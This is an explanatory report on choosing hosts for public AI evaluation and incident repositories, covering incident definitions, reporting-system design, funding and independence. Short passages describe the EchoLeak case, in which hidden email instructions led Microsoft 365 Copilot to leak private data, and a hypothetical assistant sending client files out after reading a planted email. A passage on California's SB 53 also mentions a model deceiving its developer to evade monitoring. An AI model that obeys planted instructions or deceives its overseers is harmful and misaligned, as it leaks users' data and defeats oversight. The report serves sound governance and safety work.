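# Who Should Host Public Repositories of AI Evaluation Results and Incident Reports

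## What the repositories hold and what a host decides

Public repositories of AI safety records are collections that outsiders can search and cite. Some hold evaluation results, which show how an AI model performed in a test. Others hold incident reports, which describe events in which an AI system caused harm or, on broader definitions, could have caused it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several uses for incident information, including preventing repeats of past harms, spotting new risks and estimating risks for insurance policies. Evaluation results help people decide whether to deploy a model or allow someone else to deploy it.

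A repository's host is the body with final authority over it. Nonprofits, universities, government bodies, an intergovernmental organisation and AI companies all keep collections of AI evaluation results or incident reports. The choice of host matters because these records concern the products of companies that have a strong interest in what the repository includes.

### Evaluation results

An evaluation result is the recorded outcome of a test of an AI model, together with the conditions under which the tester ran it. The outcome means little without those conditions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation and industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect if the tester used a different set of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. A second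 model that scores 87% may be no better than the first, but someone who finds only the two percentages in a repository will still rank it higher.

A useful record therefore has many fields. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the kind of use it was meant to represent, how they measured and scored the answers, and which version of the model they tested. The record should also include settings such as the temperature (which governs how random the model's outputs are) and any standing instructions in the prompt. If a second AI model graded the answers, the record should give that model's version and the prompt it received. The last field is for any ties between the evaluator and the developer, the company or group that built the model. A short entry might read: version 2 of model X, tested by an outside institute that the developer paid, 100 chemistry questions, temperature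 zero, 83 correct, interval 74 to 89.

Some of this material cannot go on a public page. Questions about building weapons or carrying out cyberattacks could help an attacker, and even harmless questions lose their value as tests once later models have trained on them. ISED distinguishes what evaluators can tell the public, what they can tell trusted bodies such as governments, and what the developer needs to know to fix a fault. The host of a repository like Every Eval Ever, which collects results from many testers in a common format, has to decide early how much of the test itself the repository will hold.

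### Incident reports

An incident report describes an event outside the test setting. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, the manual for a nonprofit collection of such events, distinguish reports from incident entries. A report is a source document, such as a news article or court filing. An incident entry is the editors' own short account of the event, and several reports may support it.

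One of the editors' example titles concerns an emergency bankruptcy motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained AI-generated legal errors. The editors add the date of the event and a description of about 500 characters to a title like this. They then record who developed the AI system, who used it, who was harmed or nearly harmed (here the court and the parties to the case) and which system was involved. If the AI tool a law firm used is not in the public record, the editors must not guess at its developer.

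People with inside knowledge could supply more. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form that also asks for the reporter's role, the model version, the safeguards in place, the number of people affected and the suspected causes. The reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. Because the facts of an incident tend to come out slowly, the form allows for a first report, follow-ups and a final report under one ID number. Editors who work from press coverage will often have to leave many of these fields empty.

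### Four definitions and one near miss

Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions were still inconsistent a year later. Much of the disagreement is about near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

The AI Incident Database accepts reports of near harm as well as harm. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. They count an event as near harm only if a chain of events could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it.

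The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an "AI incident" has led to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to such harm. Hazards include near misses as well as circumstances in which no accident was close.

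The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues read this definition as covering only harm that has happened, not near misses.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful models, uses the term "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows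 materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose a factory robot starts to move dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power before anyone is hurt. Atherton and McGregor use this case as an example of near harm, so the AI Incident Database would record it as an incident. It is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, but not a serious incident under the EU AI Act, because nobody was harmed. SB 53 would not cover it either. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and even if such a model controlled the robot, loss of control counts only when it causes death or injury.

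If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, Atherton and McGregor would usually leave the event out, since a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The OECD's definition has no such exception, so on a plain reading the event could still qualify as a hazard.

SB 53 is broader than the EU rules in one respect, however. Its clause on deception requires no harm, so a model caught evading its developer's monitoring could trigger a report in California without being a serious incident in the EU. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a report to the EU authorities about a general-purpose model can include data on near misses, but as supporting information about a serious incident that has already occurred.

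The deception clause in AGORA's text leaves out behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and Atherton and McGregor normally exclude failures that stay inside testing. Such findings belong with evaluation results rather than incident reports, but in practice some are recorded as incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Three of the twelve matching entries were reports of safety tests.

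Even a repository that accepts near misses may hold few incidents that are clearly near misses. One set of labels, covering only part of the AI Incident Database, classifies 41 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

### What the host controls

A host can admit, classify, correct, and remove records, restrict who sees them, comment on them in public, and close the repository. Definitions guide admission and classification, but someone still has to apply them. At the AI Incident Database, editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows as new cases arrive. The OECD uses software for most of the sorting in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. OpenAI language models screen about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and discard nearly all of them. The OECD gives the number kept each day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

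Classification can change what a collection appears to show. In the OECD's monitor, an event that the software first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of the three articles about it describe a hazard. An entry may also represent one person or a very large group. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two names for the same organisation alters the counts, so a company's total can change even when nothing new has happened.

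Entries have to be corrected or removed when the evidence changes. For example, if later reporting shows that a supposed deepfake was genuine footage, editors have to revise, reclassify or remove the entry, and the host decides whether readers can see the change.

Some collections restrict access so much that they are not repositories in the sense used here. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, receives the reports that SB 53 requires, but the law exempts those reports from public records requests. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

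A host can easily misuse public comment, the power to tell readers what the records mean. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use leads to harm. A host that announces a rise in incidents as a rise in danger has not separated these factors.

A repository's closure does the least damage when others already hold a complete copy. The AI Incident Database, for example, offers its full contents for download. A downloaded copy preserves past entries, but nobody will add new ones unless another organization takes over the work.

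### Host, operator, funder and infrastructure provider

A repository's host has authority over its records, but running the repository involves three other roles. The operator checks and enters the records, the funder pays for the repository, and the infrastructure provider owns the servers or platform that store the files. One body may fill all four roles, but a university could also host a repository that a small nonprofit edits under contract, with a foundation's money and on a cloud company's servers. Only the university could order the removal of a record, but the nonprofit could halt the repository by stopping work, the foundation by letting its grant lapse, and the cloud company by suspending the account.

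The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor comes fairly close to this. It appears under the OECD's name and terms, an OECD expert group develops it, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports it. It also has suppliers that don't fit neatly into any of the four roles. The company Event Registry provides the news data, and OpenAI's models sort the events and write the summaries. OpenAI is also a developer whose products can be the subject of an entry. The OECD sets the definitions, and nothing in its account of its method suggests that OpenAI influences individual decisions, but a change of model could change what the monitor records.

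This table lists the incident repositories that Sidhu and colleagues discuss. A dash means that none of the works named above identifies the funder.

| Repository | Host | Funder | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | – | Incidents and issues, with the source reports behind them |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | Incidents and hazards from international news |
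| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC | – | Publicly known events that caused or could cause harm |
| AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Initiative | – | Incidents sorted by MIT's categories of risk |

### Why the two kinds of record differ for a host

Good scores help developers sell their models, so the host of an evaluation repository can expect willing submitters. Its main worry is the results they withhold. Developers have a reason not to report incidents at all, because a report gives regulators, competitors and potential litigants material to use against them.

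SB 53 follows the same split. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model. Their incident reports go to a state office, which may share them with other parts of government but does not have to publish them. A host with no legal power to demand reports has to rely on the press and volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases capture only a fraction of the harms, and that they favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones.

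Disputes about scores also tend to be easier to settle than disputes about incidents. When a developer contests a score, another tester with the same model version, settings and questions can often run the test again. An incident can't be rerun, and the logs that would show what happened usually belong to the developer or to the organisation that used the system. The host may therefore have no way to choose between two conflicting accounts.

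An incident database often publishes accusations against named companies or people. Atherton and McGregor's governing principle is that the database records allegations and does not judge every factual claim. Their editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" while a lawsuit is pending, keep the cautious wording after a settlement without an admission of wrongdoing, and state a violation as fact once a court or regulator has found one. The OECD says it does not independently verify the third-party information in its incident monitor. A poor evaluation score may also embarrass a developer, but a dispute over a score is about measurement, while an incident entry can amount to a claim that a company's product injured someone.

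The injured person may also not want to appear in a searchable database. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out an elderly scam victim's name if it adds nothing to the account, and to record only the group the person belongs to. Evaluation results seldom raise this problem. Their host needs staff who can check a method and keep test questions secret, while a host of incident reports needs editors who can word an accusation fairly and a lawyer to consult when the accused party objects.

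## Settle what the repository is for

The staff and powers a host needs depend on how people intend to use the records. Engineers who want to prevent a repeat of an incident need a frank account of what went wrong, while people who want a company held accountable for harm need a body that can investigate and impose penalties. Few bodies can offer both, so anyone choosing a host has to settle the purpose first.

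The purpose of AI incident repositories is still unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues list it among the field's open problems, and the proposed reporting forms reflect the disagreement. The European Commission's draft template concentrates on identifying the product by database ID, serial number and software version, and leaves firm conclusions about the cause to a final report. The OECD's framework includes questions about the setting, the system's autonomy, and whether human error or deliberate misuse contributed. The Commission's template may be enough to start an investigation, but an engineer at another company would learn little from it.

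### How Wei and Heim compared nine industries

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* is the fullest attempt to match design choices to purposes. From 22 safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim selected nine that had public information about their reporting systems, good documentation, at least two kinds of reporting party, and systems that were not mainly for emergencies. They studied these industries as they operate in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

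The authors then picked reporting systems from each industry and classified them on seven dimensions: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does afterwards. Proposals for AI reporting often leave several of these open. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles on the subject and found that only three covered all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss anonymity, and 13 did not specify who would send the reports, who would receive them, or both.

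Their two most important findings for choosing a host are that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, and that eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond independent databases (collections run by private organisations).

This comparison can't show that any design made an industry safer. Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with robust reporting, so they had no comparison group of industries without it. They also required at least two kinds of reporting party, which favoured industries with several channels and makes the result of eight in nine less surprising. They did not weigh costs against benefits, and they accept that other policies might achieve learning or accountability better. Their findings indicate which choices tend to go together in established systems, but some of those choices may not suit AI.

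### Why fines and voluntary reports conflict

In Wei and Heim's framework, learning means preventing future harm by improving products and procedures. Accountability means holding someone responsible for past harm through penalties or required corrections, which may also deter others from carelessness.

Suppose a company's AI tool recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a nurse notices before the patient takes it. The company learns of the error and considers reporting it to a voluntary scheme run by a regulator that can issue fines. No law requires the report, so the company faces no penalty for silence. A report would give the regulator evidence it might never have found, and a future plaintiff might obtain it too. The benefit would go largely to other companies, including competitors, that could avoid the same mistake. The company's safest choice is to say nothing. If enough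 companies reason this way, the regulator hears mainly about events that would have become public anyway, and no one outside the companies involved learns from the rest.

There is some evidence that potential reporters think this way. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Actual reporting might rise by less than these stated intentions suggest. US aviation dealt with the problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System.

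A recipient without legal powers can credibly promise not to punish anyone, but it can't make anyone report. If a developer refuses to give a nonprofit the logs of an incident, the nonprofit can't impose a penalty and has no right to inspect the system. It also can't tell whether a voluntary account leaves out the most damaging part. Wei and Heim report that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, which they take as a sign that the database lacks support from industry and government. By contrast, manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration, according to an estimate Wei and Heim cite.

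Patients, customers and outside researchers, however, have no fine to fear, and may report only because the recipient can act on the problem. Wei and Heim cite evidence that product safety has improved where members of the public, outside experts or users can report to regulators, especially regulators with enforcement powers. Their only source for the improvement itself is a 2004 study by Geier and Geier, so its size in other industries is uncertain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives another reason for government to receive reports: officials can discover new kinds of harm without specifying in advance what they are looking for.

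A regulator is therefore a sensible host for public complaints but a poor one for voluntary admissions by industry. Wei and Heim suggest that policymakers with both goals may need several systems, each with one goal. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, makes a compatible case for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting within one standardised framework.

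### Who knows about an incident

A host also has to consider where people report problems, which is rarely to the government first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, a repository that relies on the public to submit reports will miss most complaints. Its host would need the companies that run AI services to share the reports they receive, by agreement or by law.

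Those companies don't see everything either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a company that deploys an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might not see the agent's later effects. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Using several sources can improve a repository's coverage, as it does in aviation. The US aviation regulator's systems capture about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, according to a study that Wei and Heim describe. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add details to another 7% that others have already filed. A host that wants similar coverage for AI must be able to recognise and combine reports of the same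 event.

The type of incident affects who can handle the report. Wei and Heim distinguish safety incidents, in which a system harms people, property or the environment, from security incidents, in which an outsider exploits a weakness in the system. Details of a security weakness may help the next attacker, whereas sharing details of a safety hazard helps others avoid it. A host that accepts security reports therefore needs somewhere private to keep them and a contact at the developer who can fix the fault. The third type is rights incidents, such as unlawful discrimination. Most of the safety reporting systems Wei and Heim studied do not accept these, so a host that wants to include them can't simply copy an aviation or nuclear scheme, and will need staff who know the relevant law.

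How far an event has progressed towards harm also matters. Wei and Heim describe four stages. A hazard is a condition or capability that could cause harm, and it becomes a hazardous situation once the system is in a setting where that harm could happen. A near miss or a harm event can follow. Many evaluation results belong at the hazard stage, because a test can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone outside the laboratory encounters it. Outside testers often hold this information, and they may need a different reporting channel from users who have suffered harm.

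Near misses are the most plentiful source of lessons. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harm events. Few near misses lead to a lawsuit or news story, so usually only insiders know about them. A host that wants these reports has to earn insiders' trust. Wei and Heim found agreement in the safety literature that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI.

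### Duties, names and powers

Only a government can make reporting a legal duty. In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with such duties for general-purpose AI: China, the EU, California and South Korea. In the industries they studied, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, and voluntary reporting covers near misses and hazards. Mengesha and colleagues judged that, as of May 2026, most AI deployments worldwide were outside any incident reporting framework. In most places, then, a host can either run a voluntary scheme or compile public sources.

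A legal duty to report incidents can change behaviour. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. The wording of the duty also matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. A duty to report may also lead companies to keep fewer records if they expect their reports to turn up in court.

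The next choice is who learns the reporter's name. In an open system the name is available to others, in a confidential system the recipient knows it but protects it, and in an anonymous system only the reporter knows it. Anonymity protects a frightened employee best, but the host can't call back to ask which model version was involved. A confidential system allows that call, but before promising confidentiality, the host should find out whether a court, a public records request or another agency could force it to reveal the name. Most mandatory systems for companies are open or confidential, since the authorities need to know who has complied.

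Wei and Heim's last dimension covers what happens after a report arrives. The recipient can share information with other organisations, disclose it to the public, audit the company or take regulatory action. A nonprofit or university can share and disclose, but it can audit a developer only with the developer's consent and can't order a correction. If a repository is meant to get faults fixed, such a host needs a reliable way to pass cases to someone with the power to act.

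### What public databases lack

Public AI incident databases are generally meant to help people learn from incidents, but they contain little of the information that would explain why one happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of missing information. The first is activity logs, which would show what the user typed, what the system read and did, and any reasoning the model wrote out. The second is system details, including the exact version, its settings and recent changes. The third is information about tools, including which browsers, accounts and other software the agent could use, what it tried to do with them and which errors came back.

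EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the gaps matter. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without any action by the user. Researchers discovered the problem and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had failed to filter the malicious text, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for a genuine request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the logs and any reasoning the model wrote to decide which, and details of the patch to judge whether Microsoft had fixed the right thing.

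Developers can use this material to analyse their own incidents, but outsiders can't check the results. A regulator could demand the material, although Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical staff to make sense of it. If only the regulator sees the full record, the public needs some way to judge the regulator's work, such as partial release of the data.

Reporting delays make the problem worse. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's default was to keep users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days, or up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. Chatbot incidents may be reported faster, but if one took that long, logs kept for 30 days would be deleted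 before an editor opened the case.

A repository meant to measure how often harm occurs also needs figures on how much the systems are used, which its host must be able to collect by law or obtain from developers. Abraham and colleagues could calculate a collision rate for self-driving vehicles because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven. They found no equally reliable measure of use for deepfakes, so they used the popularity of open-source deepfake software as a rough substitute.

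### One near miss, three recipients

Suppose a law firm's AI assistant opens an email containing hidden instructions and starts to send client files to an outside address. An IT worker notices the traffic and cuts the connection before any file leaves. The table compares three possible recipients for a report of this incident: a regulator whose reporting rules cover only actual harm, a confidential learning scheme without enforcement powers, and a public database that accepts near misses.

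| | Regulator | Confidential learning scheme | Public database |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Receives** | Probably nothing from the firm or the developer, as neither has a duty to report; perhaps a complaint from an employee, after which it can demand logs | The worker's own account, including any mistakes by the firm; logs only if the firm or developer agrees | A news article or a volunteer's submission, if word gets out; usually no logs |
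| **Publishes** | Perhaps nothing until it acts, then a decision that names the developer | A warning about this kind of attack, with names removed | A searchable entry that names the developer and describes the event as alleged |
| **Can do** | Inspect the system, order a correction, impose a fine | Question the worker further, warn other firms, ask the developer for a fix | Inform readers and group the event with similar ones |

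The learning scheme's warning would be most useful to IT staff at other firms, who could use it to decide what to check that week. It would be less useful to a firm choosing between two assistants, which would need the public entry because the scheme leaves out the product's name. Only the regulator could make the developer repair the assistant, and it might never hear of the event. Neither the regulator, the scheme nor the database should publish the text of the email while the weakness remains open.

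If the files do leave and clients lose money, the regulator receives a report where the law requires one for that kind of harm, and can then ask for the logs. Reporters are more likely to cover the story, which gives the public database something to record. But the IT worker, who may now be blamed for the loss, has more reason to keep quiet, so the learning scheme may lose its best source.

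## Test how a host could be pressured

A host can suit the repository's purpose and still be unable to publish a record that a powerful party wants withheld. One way to test for this is to imagine the most damaging record the host could plausibly receive, such as a tester's result showing that a major funder's newest model gives working instructions for a weapon, and ask who could stop the host from publishing it and how. The table lists six channels of pressure to check and the documents to ask for.

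| Channel | Question to ask | Document that answers it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | How long could the host work without its largest funder? | Audited accounts, grant agreements | A funder can review entries before publication or end a grant at short notice |
| **Appointments** | Who chooses the director and board, and who can dismiss them? | Statutes or bylaws, register of board members' interests | Dismissal without a stated reason; board members with shares in a developer |
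| **Law** | Who could sue the host or demand its files, and who would pay the lawyers? | Insurance policy, log of legal demands | No cover for defamation; entries that vanish after a lawyer's letter |
| **Access to models and data** | What do the host and its submitters need from developers? | Access agreements, developers' terms of service | A developer can approve the text, keep the evaluator's notes or end access at will |
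| **Infrastructure** | Who could take the repository offline? | Hosting contract, list of account administrators, report of the last test of the backup | One provider holds the only copy |
| **Sale of the host** | Who could sell the repository, and what would bind the buyer? | Articles of association, data licence, terms for submitters | A buyer could close public access or use private submissions for other ends |

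A host may have to redact personal details or security arrangements, but if it won't disclose any of its grant terms, outsiders can't rule out the first warning sign in the table.

These documents won't reveal every conflict of interest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal (stepping aside from a decision) can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. For example, an editor may think that one developer is reckless or that critics of AI are hysterical. Those views won't appear in a list of contracts, so a reader can detect the bias only by looking at the editor's decisions.

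### Independence on paper and in practice

A host's formal independence is written into law, statutes or contracts. Its actual independence is its ability to publish what a powerful party wants withheld. Political scientists have studied the gap between the two in regulatory agencies, which face pressure from politicians and the companies they regulate.

*The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) describes how to measure each. For formal independence, researchers read an agency's founding rules and score features such as the length of the head's term, whether it is renewable, who appoints and dismisses the head, who can overturn the agency's decisions, and where its budget comes from. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz) looks for similar features in US agencies, including protection from removal, a board with several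 members, and a required balance between political parties.

In Gilardi and Maggetti's account, actual independence requires an agency to form its own view of what to do and to be able to act on it. Their indicators include how often staff move between the agency and the bodies it deals with, how often the agency and those bodies are in contact, and how much outsiders influence its budget and organisation.

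Gilardi and Maggetti compared the formal independence of 16 European regulators with their actual independence from politicians, and found that formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper. The Dutch telecoms regulator had strong formal protections, but they did not seem to give it much independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

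But sixteen agencies are too few to show that formal rules don't matter. The estimated slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with no relationship or a strong one. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used a different measure, based on who became chief executive of Western European agencies, and found that formal independence did much to determine actual independence. The rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a change also mattered. Both findings could be true if formal rules help mainly where someone will enforce them. A clause in a nonprofit's bylaws that protects its director won't do much if no member, court or regulator would act on a breach.

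A host can also be pressured without anyone breaking the rules that protect it. A director who has a fixed five-year term and can't be dismissed may still become cautious if a government department renews the budget every year. A developer could have a similar effect by making it known that it hires former directors. Governments can also change the conditions under which an agency works. AEI's opinion piece *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies* describes and largely welcomes a US executive order that requires independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's and submit to its cost-benefit review. *The Semi-Autonomous Administrative State* (2019), by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, advises looking past formal structure to how agencies really operate.

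A repository's past disputes can show how its host responds to pressure. It helps to ask when a funder, a government or a developer last objected to a record, who made the decision, and what the entry looks like now. An archived copy of the site can show whether the wording changed after the complaint. A new host may have had no disputes, in which case its actual independence is unknown. Gilardi and Maggetti found that older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, and that agencies active in European networks of regulators were more independent of industry. A host might benefit in the same way from close partners in other countries, since they would notice a missing record and could protest. Nobody has tested this for repositories.

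The check should cover governments and developers separately. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that an agency with little independence from politicians is likely to be more independent from industry, because it can't serve both. Independence doesn't guarantee good work either. Gilardi and Maggetti describe the UK's Financial Services Authority as independent both formally and in practice, yet critics blamed it for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

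### What funding does to published findings

The best evidence on whether funding affects findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

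Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

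The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method and did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane concluded that these checks could not explain the sponsorship bias. A company might, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative or choose an outcome on which it expects to do well. Some of the difference could also arise because companies pay for trials of products they already have reason to think will work.

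More recent evidence supports this. Among the 409 industry-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of those funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviewed 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients, and found no significant link between funder and conclusion. However, conclusions were positive in 32 of its 40 industry trials and 7 of the 11 with declared non-industry funding. The ratio, about 1.26, is close to Cochrane's figure, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance.

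The sponsors in these studies paid for research, whereas a repository host usually publishes other people's results, so these numbers don't transfer directly to hosts. The evidence applies most directly to the people who submit evaluation results, and it's a good reason to show who paid for each test next to its score. A host can't rely on checking methods to filter out the effect of sponsorship, because such checks failed to detect it in medicine.

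The host's funding could still affect decisions that involve judgement, such as which records it accepts, how it words a summary, which benchmark it puts at the top of the page and how quickly it acts on a complaint. No study in the Cochrane review measured such decisions. A host could measure them by logging every submission and complaint, including the rejected ones, and comparing how it treated funders and non-funders. If it changed an entry after 12 of 15 complaints from funders but only 10 of 50 from other companies, it would need to explain the difference. The funders' complaints might have been better founded, so someone independent should read a sample from both groups.

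### A funding calculation

The figures in this example are invented. A nonprofit repository costs $1.0 million a year to run and has $0.5 million in reserves. Five funders cover the costs, with shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

0.40² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.265

The index would be 1 with a single funder and 0.20 with five equal funders. The nonprofit's index is 0.265, so its funding is about as concentrated as if it came from 3.8 equal funders (1 ÷ 0.265).

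If the largest funder leaves, the host's income falls to $0.6 million a year, leaving it $0.4 million short each year. Its $0.5 million in reserves would cover that gap for 15 months.

| What happens | Yearly gap | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder leaves | $0.40M | 15 months |
| Largest funder leaves and a lawsuit takes $0.2M from reserves | $0.40M | 9 months |
| Two largest funders leave | $0.65M | About 9 months |
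| All funders leave | $1.00M | 6 months |

Fifteen months may be enough to replace a foundation's grant, but the host should check how long its last few grants took to arrive. The calculation assumes that costs stay the same and that the host can spend all its reserves. Staff cuts would make the money last longer, but redundancy payments or a grant reserved for one project would make it run out sooner.

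The index doesn't account for who the funders are. Five developers with equal shares would score 0.20, which looks healthy, although all five have an interest in the records. A foundation with no stake in AI that had paid the full cost ten years in advance would score 1. The index also counts funders separately when their money may have the same source. If the 40% and 25% funders both depend on the value of one developer's shares, they are closer to one funder with 65%, and counting them that way raises the index to 0.465. A fall in the developer's share price could then remove both. The figures also leave out gifts in kind, such as free computing, and don't show whether the host softens an entry because a grant is due for renewal, which may happen even if the funder never threatens to leave.

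*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests a way to weaken the link between a developer and its assessors. Leading companies would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time, into a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors. The paper cites as a warning Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. A repository could draw on a similar fund, so that no single developer could punish it by withholding a grant. However, the companies could still collectively stop paying into the fund, and a host that relied on it for all its income would have an index of 1.

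### Access to models and data

Evaluators who take no money from developers still depend on them for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Ordinary customers can test a public model through an account, but the terms of service may forbid the most useful tests.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers who delayed work, shared findings only with close contacts or chose safer topics. These accounts come from informal discussions in the field, so they can't show how common such caution is.

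This pressure falls on submitters, and the host may never hear about it. Suppose one developer suspends the accounts of people who publish ways around its safeguards, while another does not. The repository will probably collect more bad results about the tolerant developer, and readers may conclude that its models are less safe. To reduce this bias, the host can show how many independent testers have examined each model and record when a developer refused or withdrew access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends treating "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. A repository could use the same label.

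Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbor) or suspend their accounts for such research (a technical safe harbor). In a blog post about the paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that OpenAI had extended its existing legal protections to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft. Even so, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection.

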